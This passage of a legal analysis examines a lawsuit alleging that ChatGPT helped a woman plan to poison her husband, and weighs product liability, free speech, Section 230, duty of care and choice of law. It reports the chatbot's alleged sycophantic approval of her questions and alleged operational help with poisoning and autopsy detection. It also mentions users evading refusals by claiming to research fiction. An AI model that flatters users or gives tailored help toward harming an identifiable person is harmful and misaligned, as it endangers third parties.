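Treating OpenAI like Putnam raises three difficulties. Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, while OpenAI built and trained the model that composed the answers. The mushroom guide allegedly injured its readers because it was wrong, while Gates alleges that ChatGPT's answers were useful to someone planning to hurt him. And the Ninth Circuit did not extend its reasoning to everything that contains information. It noted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do.

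GPT-4o fits neither side of that distinction well, because it is software that people use as a tool, but it produces prose. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a commentary in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have usually viewed software as a service and may not extend strict liability to chatbots. It predicts that negligence claims will depend mostly on causation and the facts of each case.

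In California's coordinated suits over social media addiction, a Los Angeles judge ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to continue. A San Francisco judge who took the same approach would narrow Gates's case but not end it.

The leading chatbot decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion on product status. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service that produced protected expression, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists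 among Conway's rulings that the app could count as a product and that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care.

Conway allowed product claims only about defects in the app's design, not about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. Garcia could satisfy that test by criticizing features such as weak age checks. Gates will find it harder, because his main complaint is about what ChatGPT told his wife. He would have to trace the answers to a design choice, such as training that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and even then OpenAI could reply that he is objecting to what ChatGPT said.

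Robin Feldman, the law professor who has compared chatbots to libraries and advisers, told the Daily Journal that courts will also ask whether a chatbot was defective or the user misused it. OpenAI could argue that planning a poisoning is an extreme misuse. But California law generally excuses a manufacturer only from misuse it could not have foreseen. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse questions about poisoning people has foreseen that users will ask them.

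### Free speech

The First Amendment can limit private lawsuits as well as government bans, because a court that orders someone to pay damages for speech is using state power. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson defended this protection for chatbots in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). A program has no rights of its own, but its makers have a right to speak and its users have a right to receive information. On this argument, Cheryl Gates was entitled to ask about a poisonous shrub and read the answer, even though no human wrote it.

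California courts have applied free-speech protection against a non-user before. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a nine-year-old girl sued NBC for negligence after other minors assaulted her, allegedly copying a scene from a film the network had broadcast. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred her claim because NBC had not incited the attack. If courts treat ChatGPT's answers like a broadcast, Gates will probably lose too, since a claim of incitement would require proof that OpenAI meant to bring about the crime.

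Conway declined to give Character Technologies that protection, writing that she was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage of the case. This left the company free to try again with more evidence, and she agreed that it could invoke its users' right to receive speech. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, overstates the decision when it summarizes it as a ruling that the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention. In expressing her doubts, Conway relied on a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), who had questioned whether a decision made by an algorithm without human involvement is protected expression.

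Even if the answers are speech, the First Amendment doesn't protect all speech that helps someone commit a crime. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man who had bought it followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. Their relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. The relatives, like Gates, had not bought or read anything from the company they sued.

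Paladin, the publisher, made the case easier by conceding, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book and had assisted this killer. OpenAI has conceded nothing similar, and it will say that it trains its models to refuse requests for help with crimes. The Fourth Circuit also suggested that the First Amendment might require proof of intent in such cases, to protect people who publish information for legitimate reasons and merely foresee that a criminal might use it. *Rice* therefore helps plaintiffs who accuse OpenAI of deliberately helping a criminal, as some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs do, more than it helps those who accuse it of carelessness. Paladin settled before trial, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

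For a negligence claim, *Weirum* is again more useful to Gates. The radio station raised the First Amendment, and the California Supreme Court briefly rejected the defense, reasoning that free speech does not excuse causing physical injury with words. The *Olivia N.* court distinguished *Weirum* because the station had encouraged its listeners to act dangerously. Much will therefore depend on whether ChatGPT's replies to Cheryl Gates look more like a film she chose to imitate or encouragement directed at her.

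Gates's strongest answer to the speech defense may be that the conversation was private and written for one user. Courts protect books and films partly because punishing a publisher for one reader's misconduct would deprive everyone else of the work. If ChatGPT had refused to write the alleged plan for Cheryl Gates, no other reader would have lost anything. OpenAI can reply that a model trained to refuse her would also refuse some people with innocent reasons for asking. That reply is strong for general questions about poisons but weak for a plan to poison a particular man.

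### Answers available elsewhere

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri defended ChatGPT's conversations with the Florida State gunman, saying the chatbot had given "factual responses" that people could find widely online and had not encouraged illegal activity (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

The same could be said of much of what Cheryl Gates allegedly asked. Gardening guides and poison-control websites explain that oleander is toxic because people need to know. A librarian who lends a book on poisonous plants owes no duty to the reader's spouse, and it would be strange if a company owed one because it provided the same facts faster.

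Legally, this is mainly an argument about causation. California judges may instruct juries that conduct is not a substantial factor in causing an injury if the same injury would have happened without it. If Cheryl Gates could have learned everything from a search engine in an afternoon, OpenAI can say that ChatGPT made no difference. But the test is what would have happened without ChatGPT, and the availability of information doesn't prove that a particular person would have found, understood and acted on it.

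The public availability of the facts is also a weaker excuse for the way ChatGPT allegedly put them together. Unlike a library, which holds the same books for everyone, an adviser listens to one person's circumstances, picks out the relevant facts, answers follow-up questions and comments on the plan. A reference book can't respond to a reader's reasons, as ChatGPT allegedly did when it told Cheryl Gates that she was asking about autopsies "for exactly the right reason."

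In her Florida State suit, Tiru Chabba's widow makes a related argument about the order of the questions. Her complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, alleges that the information the gunman sought, taken "cumulatively," gave reason for concern that he planned to cause harm, possibly at his own university. Each answer might have been harmless alone, but a librarian who heard every question in sequence might well have stopped answering, and ChatGPT had access to the earlier messages in the conversation.

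In Gates's case the sequence is more ambiguous, because his wife's stated fear of being poisoned would explain why she went from discussing her marriage to discussing a poisonous shrub and then autopsies. The library comparison works reasonably well for OpenAI up to that point. It fails if the full logs show that ChatGPT then gave her operational details, as the complaint alleges, because self-protection would not explain why she needed them.

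### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. This is why people defamed or threatened on social media usually can't sue the platform over the post.

*Herrick v. Grindr* (2019) shows how far this protection can extend against someone in Gates's position. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men who expected sex to his home and workplace. Herrick had closed his account about a year before this began. After he and others had complained to Grindr about a hundred times, he sued, arguing among other things that the app was defectively designed because it lacked effective tools for stopping impersonators.

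The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld the dismissal of his claims. It concluded that his objections to the app's design were really about how Grindr handled content his former boyfriend had written. His failure-to-warn claim also failed on causation, because a warning he might have seen when he joined had no connection to what another user did years later. Gates faces the same difficulty with warnings, and he may never have had an account.

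*Herrick* is not binding in California, and the Second Circuit issued it in a form that doesn't set precedent even in New York. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit held in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) that Section 230 did not apply to a suit by the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash after one of them used a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The court reasoned that the parents blamed Snap for creating the filter, not for anything a user had posted.

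OpenAI has a harder case than Grindr because GPT-4o wrote the replies to Cheryl Gates, whereas the former boyfriend wrote the fake Grindr profiles. Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information provided by "another" party, and it counts anyone responsible for creating information "in whole or in part" as a provider of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* that content generated by artificial intelligence might not be protected.

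OpenAI's best reply is that other people provided the underlying information, because the model learned from their writing and responded to the user's prompts. This is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much less persuasive when the model writes a new plan. OpenAI has a better Section 230 argument against the claim that it should have acted on Cheryl Gates's messages, because she wrote them.

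Some scholars think courts already interpret Section 230 too narrowly. In 2023, the state and federal judges overseeing the main social media addiction cases both refused to dismiss them under Section 230. Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”*, "vigorously" disagreed with both rulings and wondered if they would survive on appeal. In March 2026, Martin reports, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harms to children. An appeals court could still side with Goldman, but that would help OpenAI only if ChatGPT's sentences count as someone else's content.

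Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defendants' side, concludes from recent rulings that courts have narrowed immunity defenses without eliminating them, and that companies can still contest duty, injury and causation. It cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a New York federal court dismissed claims over gambling addiction because that state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Gates alleges a serious physical injury, so OpenAI would have to win on duty or causation instead.

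### Rulings in 2026

By early December 2026, no California court was reported to have ruled on any of these defenses in a chatbot injury suit. The only reported 2026 ruling on a motion to dismiss such a suit came from Judge Seeborg, who refused to halt the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had invoked the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a parallel case in state court. According to Courthouse News, Seeborg found that the doctrine allowed him to stop the case but did not require him to, and he accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law."

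He did not rule on duty, product status, free speech, public availability or Section 230. The estate's claims include strict liability and negligence, for both design and failure to warn, so OpenAI can still raise all of those defenses against the estate. The ruling is at most modestly encouraging for Gates.

The pending motions may not settle the question of duty soon. In the Florida State case, a federal judge would apply state law that differs from California's. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI has argued in a motion quoted by Weichel that British Columbia's courts and jurors are "best suited" to decide questions about the province's law, policing and schools. If Judge Corley agrees, she may never decide whether OpenAI owed a duty.

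The coordinated California proceeding is more likely to produce a ruling that matters to Gates. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local news site Focal News, reports that the proceeding has grown from twelve suits to 33. But users or their families brought most of the known cases, where nobody disputes that OpenAI owed its own customer some care. A judge in such a case could decide that ChatGPT is a product, or that its answers are not protected speech, without deciding whether OpenAI owed a duty to people who never used it.

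Settlements could delay an answer further. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the *Garcia* defendants appeal early, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Rinkerman reports that the parties to *Montoya v. Character Technologies*, a Colorado suit over another teenager's death, also reached an agreement in principle that month. So no appeals court has reviewed the one detailed decision that rejected a chatbot maker's main defenses, and a San Francisco judge is free to disagree with it.

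## The view that a product maker answers to anyone it foreseeably injures

Since 1969, California law has allowed people to sue over defective products that they neither bought nor used. Lawyers for people hurt by someone else's use of a chatbot want courts to apply that rule to ChatGPT. They can concede that OpenAI had no duty to control Cheryl Gates and still argue that it is liable to anyone foreseeably injured by the text its own product generated.

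Jane Doe has already sued on this theory. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) claims strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn. The same claims come first in the *First Amended Complaint* of Adam Raine's parents, who sued over a user's death. Doe's first claim, negligent entrustment, depends instead on what OpenAI knew about her stalker, because it covers giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver.

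OpenAI's liability depends heavily on whether a court calls the chatbot a product. If it does, a body of law that some would call "highly punitive" would apply, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides. The slides note that most states allow strict liability for products. Courts have also awarded punitive damages, meant to punish rather than compensate, against companies that knew of a danger and failed to warn of it. Gates's allegation that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety could support such an award if he seeks one.

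### Why bystanders can sue

The 1969 rule comes from a crash near Los Angeles. Sandra Elmore was driving a Rambler station wagon with fewer than 2,800 miles on it when a witness saw sparks underneath. The Rambler swerved across the highway and struck Anna May Waters's car. Both women sued the Rambler's maker, American Motors. An engineer testified that the drive shaft, which carries power to the wheels, had come loose before the collision, but the trial judge ended the case without letting the jury decide it.

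The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969). Justice Peters wrote that strict liability depends on a defect and an injury and doesn't require a sale to the injured person. It therefore didn't matter that Waters had no contract with American Motors, or that the company had never promised her that the Rambler was safe. Buyers can inspect a car and choose a reputable brand, but "the bystander ordinarily has no such opportunities," so he thought that if the law treated the two groups differently, it should protect bystanders more.

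That reasoning fits James Gates's case well. He could not choose his wife's chatbot, test how it handled questions about poison, or stop using it when its answers became alarming. Only she or OpenAI might have had a chance to notice a flaw in GPT-4o.

The Rambler's drive shaft failed by accident, but Cheryl Gates allegedly acted on purpose. California's Supreme Court considered deliberate killings with a product in *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), after a gunman murdered eight people in a San Francisco office tower. Survivors and relatives sued the maker of two of the guns and lost. The court relied on a state law that then protected gun makers from claims that a gun's dangers outweighed its benefits, and the legislature repealed that law the following year. *Merrill* therefore doesn't prevent James Gates from suing a chatbot maker, but it doesn't show that his claim would succeed.

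OpenAI can also point out that any poison in the drinks came from someone else. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the same court refused to hold a valve maker liable for asbestos in parts that other companies had supplied. But it said a defendant could be liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it took a substantial part in creating a harmful combination of products. James Gates has a good argument that his case falls within these exceptions if ChatGPT told his wife, Cheryl, what to use and how, as he alleges, but probably not if it only answered general questions about a shrub.

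### Making the danger worse

Gates must also establish a duty of care for his negligence claims. In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), the family of a motorist killed during a radio station's contest could establish one without a special relationship. Mosk reasoned in his opinion that the rule against a duty to control other people protects those who merely fail to help, but that someone who makes another person's position worse has created a risk and owes that person ordinary care.

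The station stressed that nobody had been hurt in the contest before. Mosk rejected the argument because it would leave the first person injured without a remedy. The disc jockey had seen cars following him from stop to stop, and it was foreseeable that teenagers who had missed one prize would race for the next. By the same logic, OpenAI can't defend itself by showing that no earlier user had poisoned anyone with ChatGPT's help.

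OpenAI has a better argument about usefulness. Mosk weighed the danger of the contest against its value and noted that the station could have entertained its audience with a safer format. A chatbot that answers questions about medicine and plants is far more useful than a race for $25, and making it safer may make it less useful.

The trial judge in *Weirum* told the jurors that anyone who undertakes to direct another person's actions must do so with care. That instruction would help a plaintiff who alleges step-by-step guidance, but the Supreme Court didn't endorse its wording. The court held only that the station could not complain about the instruction, because it had asked for a similar one.

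The teenagers in *Weirum* were careless, so Gates may prefer a case about a deliberate crime. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), a student alleged that a school administrator had molested her after former employers recommended him without disclosing earlier complaints. She had never seen the recommendations. According to Chin's opinion in the case, the writer of a recommendation letter can be liable to a third person for a misrepresentation that creates a foreseeable and substantial risk of physical harm.

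How much *Randi W.* helps Gates depends on what his wife believed. In *Randi W.*, the school that hired the administrator had allegedly been misled. The cases are similar if ChatGPT encouraged false beliefs about James Gates and his wife acted on them. But if she knew what she was doing and wanted accurate information about poison, nobody misled her, and *Randi W.* gives him little support beyond the principle that words can injure someone who never read them.

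### The *Rowland* factors

Even when a company's own conduct creates a danger, a California judge can excuse it from the duty of care for reasons of public policy. The considerations come from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest cut his hand on a broken faucet handle in an apartment bathroom. Kruger's opinion in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) lists them:

- how foreseeable harm to the plaintiff was
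- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered an injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it
- how morally blameworthy that conduct was
- whether a duty would help prevent future harm
- how much a duty would burden the defendant, and what it would mean for the community
- whether insurance against the risk is available, affordable and common

Kruger held that these factors can limit or remove a duty but can't create one. So Gates must first persuade the judge either that ChatGPT's answers made his position worse or that a special relationship existed. If he does, OpenAI can use the factors to argue for an exception.

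In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), the court told judges to apply the factors to a whole category of conduct. The judge in Gates's case would therefore consider whether chatbot makers in general should escape liability when their products help users plan to injure someone. The details of this marriage would matter less to that decision than to a jury's.

At that level, foreseeability favors Gates. OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with violence because it expects some people to ask for it, and the person most obviously at risk is the one the user wants to injure. OpenAI's best reply is that the early questions about oleander gave no clear sign of danger, but a jury would normally consider that point when deciding whether the company was careless.

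The **certainty of injury** also favors Gates for now. He alleges cardiac symptoms and confusion, which a judge would accept as true when ruling on a challenge to the pleadings. His lack of medical treatment could seriously weaken his case later, because he would have to prove what made him ill.

**Closeness of connection** is much harder for James Gates to show. The *Modisette* court relied heavily on this factor when it excused Apple, and here Cheryl Gates allegedly formed an intention, obtained a substance and put it in a drink before he was injured. The more specific ChatGPT's alleged plan was, the weaker the comparison with Apple.

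To assess **moral blame**, a judge would look at OpenAI's conduct, even if Cheryl Gates was far more to blame. Courts usually give this factor much weight only when the conduct was worse than ordinary carelessness. Evidence that managers knew of the danger and released the model anyway to increase usage would qualify. According to Law360's summary, the complaint makes the more general allegation that OpenAI puts engagement ahead of safety. No internal documents showing what managers knew have become public in this case.

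The **prevention of future harm** favors a duty, because OpenAI can change a model's behavior for every user at once and potential targets can do almost nothing to protect themselves. Criminal law already deters poisoners to some extent, but it gives a chatbot maker no reason to improve the chatbot's refusals.

The **burden on OpenAI and the community** depends on how the judge defines the duty. A duty to refuse to write plans for poisoning a spouse would deprive legitimate users of very little. A duty to have people read private conversations for signs of marital violence would be expensive and intrusive, and would flag many frightened or angry people who intend no harm.

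OpenAI might also argue that a duty to non-users could expose it to claims from almost anyone a user knows. The California Supreme Court addressed a similar worry in *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), which concerned asbestos fibers that workers carried home on their clothes. It held that companies owed a duty to members of a worker's household, but not to other people exposed through the worker. A judge could similarly limit a chatbot maker's duty, for example to people the user identified as targets in the conversation.

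**Insurance** is the least developed point. Ordinary liability policies generally exclude deliberate harm, so a poisoner's insurer is unlikely to pay the person poisoned. OpenAI can spread such losses across many customers more easily than an injured person can bear them. But no public information shows what insurance OpenAI has for claims like this one or how much additional coverage would cost.

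Together, the factors favor a narrow duty not to give tailored help with injuring a particular person. They offer much less support for a duty to work out from ambiguous questions that a user is dangerous. Gates should therefore base his negligence case mainly on the alleged plan.

### Two tests for a defective design

If Gates has brought strict liability claims, the jury would examine the product itself, under rules the California Supreme Court set out after a construction accident in Santa Cruz. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when its load of lumber seemed to tip. He jumped off on his coworkers' advice, and a piece of lumber hit him. The jury in his case sided with the manufacturer, 10 to 2, but the court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly.

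*Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978) gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product, when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that the design caused their injury, in which case the manufacturer loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

The consumer-expectations test looks useful to Gates because most people would probably expect a chatbot to refuse to help with a poisoning. The court in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited this test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI would argue that a language model is too complicated for that. A judge might accept the argument for the oleander questions, where ordinary users could disagree about the right answer, and still let jurors decide whether they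 expect a chatbot to write someone a murder plan.

A jury applying the risk-benefit test can consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what that design would cost, and what would be lost by adopting it. Tobriner put the burden of proof on manufacturers because most of this evidence is technical information they hold. In Gates's case, that would include how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o. But the burden shifts only after Gates shows that the design caused his injury, which may be the hardest thing for him to prove.

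Strict liability also helps Gates because, unlike in a negligence case, reasonable precautions are no defense if the jury concludes with hindsight that the design was unsafe for "consumers, users, or bystanders." California courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to safety improvements made after an injury, but *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) allows such evidence in strict liability cases. OpenAI's statement that it has since strengthened ChatGPT's safety features could therefore help Gates show that a safer design was feasible.

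A company also can't avoid strict liability just by defining its product's proper use narrowly. In *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp.* (1972), a metal catch on a bread van broke in a collision, and the trays it held threw the driver through the windshield. The California Supreme Court rejected the seller's argument that the van was built only for "normal" driving, because collisions are foreseeable. Users with bad intentions are foreseeable too. Still, under *Barker*, manufacturers aren't insurers for every injury involving their products, so Gates can't win just by showing that his wife used ChatGPT.

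### One question about an autopsy

Cheryl Gates allegedly asked ChatGPT whether an autopsy would reveal oleander. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse all questions about whether an autopsy can detect a particular poison, the refusal would have withheld reassurance from someone who hoped to get away with a killing. It would therefore have mainly protected alleged targets such as her husband.

Under the *Barker* factors, the danger is of the most serious kind because the injury might be death, but it is rare because most people who ask such questions don't intend to poison anyone. Training a model to refuse a topic is technically feasible, and OpenAI already does it for some requests. The main disadvantage would be to other users, including novelists working out a plot, nurses and students, relatives with doubts about a death, and people who fear that someone is poisoning them.

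Some of these users would lose more than others if the chatbot refused to answer. Nurses have professional references, and a novelist can ask a pathologist or make something up. A bare refusal could leave a frightened person without help, and Cheryl Gates said she was asking to protect herself. But an answer about autopsies wouldn't protect her either, because autopsies happen after death. She would need to know how to reach a doctor, a poison-control center or the police.

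A better design would decline the question about detection and offer that help instead. This would help honest users and give little to those who were lying, without relying on the model to tell them apart. Novelists and students would still lose some information, though a jury could reasonably find that acceptable. OpenAI could object that the same reasoning would soon cover questions about fingerprints, phone records and many other things crime writers need to know. A determined user might also get around the refusal by calling the question research for a novel.

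ChatGPT also reportedly told Cheryl Gates that she was asking "for exactly the right reason." OpenAI could have removed such approval with almost no loss to nurses, novelists or people in real danger. If GPT-4o's training made it prone to such approval, that tendency is a clearer example of a design defect than its answering questions about poisons. One screenshot can't establish it, so James Gates would need evidence of how the model usually behaved.

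Gates might not win even if ChatGPT's answer about an autopsy was clearly defective. The answer could have contributed to his illness only by making his wife less afraid of getting caught, and only if she read it before he had the drinks. The operational details that ChatGPT allegedly gave her are more directly linked to the injury, though the press has quoted the autopsy exchange more often.

### Warning someone who never sees the product

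A failure-to-warn claim fits this case less well than a design-defect claim. A warning can protect a bystander when the person who reads it wants to keep the bystander safe. A worker who learns that asbestos dust clings to clothing can change before going home to his family. A person planning a poisoning does not want to protect the victim and already knows that poison is dangerous.

The claim makes more sense if Cheryl Gates sincerely feared her husband. OpenAI might then have warned her that the chatbot tends to agree with its users and can't check what they tell it about other people. The familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't mention flattery. James Gates would also have to show that his wife would have read such a warning, believed it and acted differently. She is the best witness on that point, but she may refuse to testify because prosecutors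 can often refile charges they dropped for lack of evidence.

A warning to the general public wouldn't have helped Gates much. Even if he had known that chatbots sometimes reinforce people's suspicions, he would not have known that his wife was allegedly asking about poison, or that he should avoid a particular drink. He could have learned that only from a message about her conversations. A product warning normally describes the product, so a claim that OpenAI should have disclosed what one customer typed is about protecting an identified person.

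Even under strict liability, Gates must still show that the missing warning contributed to his injury. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Doe is also suing for failure to warn. She can make a more practical version of the claim than Gates can, because she wrote to OpenAI and it could have warned her in reply.

### California or North Carolina law

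Gates filed his suit in California, but the alleged poisoning took place in North Carolina. Section 99B-1.1 of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Chapter 99B. Products Liability* reads: "There shall be no strict liability in tort in product liability actions." If that law governs his case, Gates loses the advantages of *Elmore* and *Barker*.

The legislature added this section in 1995, after state courts had already rejected strict liability. UniCourt lists a 1980 decision that found no strict liability in the original chapter and a 1994 decision that expressly rejected it. Hedrick Gardner's *North Carolina Civil Liability* (2025), a guide from a law firm that defends companies, states the current rule as plainly as the statute does. Gates therefore has almost no chance of persuading a court that North Carolina law has an unwritten exception for him.

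Gates's better argument is that North Carolina law doesn't apply. California courts generally use their own law unless one side shows that another state's law should govern. The judge first checks whether the two states' laws differ, which they plainly do here, and then whether each state has a real interest in applying its own. If both do, the judge applies the law of the state whose interests would be harmed more if its law were not applied. The judge can make that choice separately for each issue, so California law could govern some issues in Gates's case and North Carolina law others.

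Gates can cite *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), in which the family of a Mexican man killed in a California car accident sued California residents. The California Supreme Court declined to apply Mexico's limit on damages because there were no Mexican defendants for it to protect. Here, too, North Carolina's rule would protect a California company. California also has an interest in the safety of products that companies design in the state.

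OpenAI can cite *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). A man exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma later moved to California, fell ill and sued a boiler maker based in neither state. The court applied an Oklahoma time limit that barred his claim. It reasoned that a state that limits liability to encourage business has an interest in also protecting out-of-state companies that operate there. That reasoning could cover OpenAI because ChatGPT is available in Charlotte.

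The boiler maker in *McCann* was not a California company, though, and California's main interest was in compensating someone who had moved there after his exposure. Gates's case has a stronger connection to California because OpenAI is based in San Francisco. He therefore has a reasonable argument for applying California law to the design claims, but *McCann* makes the outcome hard to predict. North Carolina courts generally apply the law of the place where the injury happened, so they would almost certainly have applied their own state's law, which gives a plaintiff in his position a good reason to sue in San Francisco.

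Under OpenAI's terms of use, California law governs disputes with its users, but James Gates never agreed to those terms in connection with his wife's account. A user suing over the same conversations might therefore be able to rely on California law more easily than he can.

If North Carolina law applies, his negligence claims could still continue. JD Supra's *FAQ for North Carolina Product Liability* gives a three-year limit for such claims, and he sued less than 16 months after the July 2025 illness. For negligent design, he would have to prove that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it made the product and that this caused his injury. He would also have to prove either that OpenAI unreasonably rejected a practical, safer design, or that no reasonable person who knew the facts would use the product. Many people use ChatGPT knowing it has flaws, so he would do better to argue for a safer design.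 Unlike under *Barker*, he would bear the burden of proof throughout.

North Carolina's failure-to-warn section makes an unusual distinction between users and everyone else. For dangers that a maker should have known about when the product left its control, the section covers the risk to any "reasonably foreseeable claimant," which can include a non-user. For dangers discovered later, it covers only the risk to a "user or consumer." What OpenAI learned about GPT-4o after its release might therefore not help Gates, unless he can show that each update was a new product or that the model never left OpenAI's control.

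A manufacturer can escape liability if someone changed the product after it left the manufacturer's control, and the statute counts a change from the product's intended "use". Planning a poisoning would seem to qualify, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it manages, so it may be unable to show that the product ever left its control. A separate defense covers use that goes against adequate instructions or warnings that the user knew about or should have known about. This defense applies even if the injured person never saw the instructions or warnings, so OpenAI could argue that Cheryl Gates's violation of its usage rules defeats her husband's claim.

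Arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product helps OpenAI in California but could hurt it under North Carolina law. There, the argument would take the case outside Chapter 99B, and OpenAI would lose the chapter's special defenses, leaving Gates with an ordinary negligence claim.

The table covers the two types of claim that the press has identified and others that appear in similar suits or that North Carolina law might allow. It assumes that the speech and Section 230 defenses fail.

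| Possible claim | California law | North Carolina law |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design | Available if ChatGPT is a product | Barred |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | Available if ChatGPT is a product, but causation is weak | Barred |
| Negligent design | Available if OpenAI owed him a duty | Available, with a heavier burden of proof and extra defenses |
| Negligent failure to warn | Available if OpenAI owed him a duty, but causation is weak | Possible for dangers knowable at release, but causation is weak |
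| Negligent undertaking | Available only if OpenAI took on a protective task and its carelessness injured him | Similar |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Requires lost money or property and does not provide damages | Not available |
| Breach of implied warranty | Unlikely, because he bought nothing from OpenAI | Possible if his wife bought a product |

The last claim depends on a provision that lets a buyer's family sue the manufacturer for breach of an implied warranty, an unwritten promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. No public report establishes whether Cheryl Gates paid for ChatGPT, and a court might regard a subscription as a service rather than goods. James Gates probably still counted as her family despite their estrangement, since they were still married.

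North Carolina law would also let OpenAI use Gates's own carelessness as a defense. Carelessness by a plaintiff can completely defeat an ordinary negligence claim there, while in California it normally just reduces the damages. The police affidavit describes a second incapacitating drink on August 18, 2025. If Gates already suspected his wife after the July illness, as KFYI reports, OpenAI could argue that he should have been more careful about what he drank at home. The defense would be much weaker if he suspected nothing until he found the note in September, as the Daily Pioneer reports. In either case, it would be hard to apply to the July illness.

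## The view that a company must protect a target it can identify

Gates could also argue that OpenAI should have protected him once it had reason to believe his wife was planning to poison him. This argument doesn't require any fault in ChatGPT's answers, so it could apply even if the chatbot had refused every request. It relies on a 1976 California decision about therapists, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*.

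### The duty of a therapist

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his therapist he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. The therapist asked the campus police to help commit him. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents. Poddar killed her that October.

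A trial judge dismissed her parents' suit at the pleading stage, but the California Supreme Court let them pursue the therapists. It held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they conclude, or should conclude by the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger to that person. Depending on the circumstances, that might mean warning the intended victim, calling the police or doing something else.

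The campus police had also heard about the threat and had briefly detained Poddar, but the court ruled that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. Gates therefore can't win on this theory just by showing that OpenAI knew about a threat.

Gates should have less trouble showing that he was identifiable. Anat Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, writes that Poddar's intended victim was identified by name, while many worrying chatbot conversations have no clear target. The court described Tarasoff as unnamed but "readily identifiable," which helps Gates more, because a woman who writes about her husband identifies him at least as clearly. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may struggle on this point. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a county released a juvenile offender who had threatened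 to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood and then killed one.

California's legislature narrowed the *Tarasoff* duty in 1985. A psychotherapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. According to Lior, a 2013 amendment renamed the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect."

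The statute removed liability for dangers that a therapist should have predicted but didn't. It covers only psychotherapists, so OpenAI can't claim its protection. Still, a judge who created a duty for chatbot makers would struggle to justify making it broader than a psychiatrist's.

Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that have recognized no such duty. In *Gregory v. Kilbride* (2002), a North Carolina appeals court said that the state does not recognize a psychiatrist's duty to warn third persons. If the San Francisco judge applies North Carolina law to this issue, Gates's argument from *Tarasoff* will probably fail.

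### Whether OpenAI has a special relationship with its users

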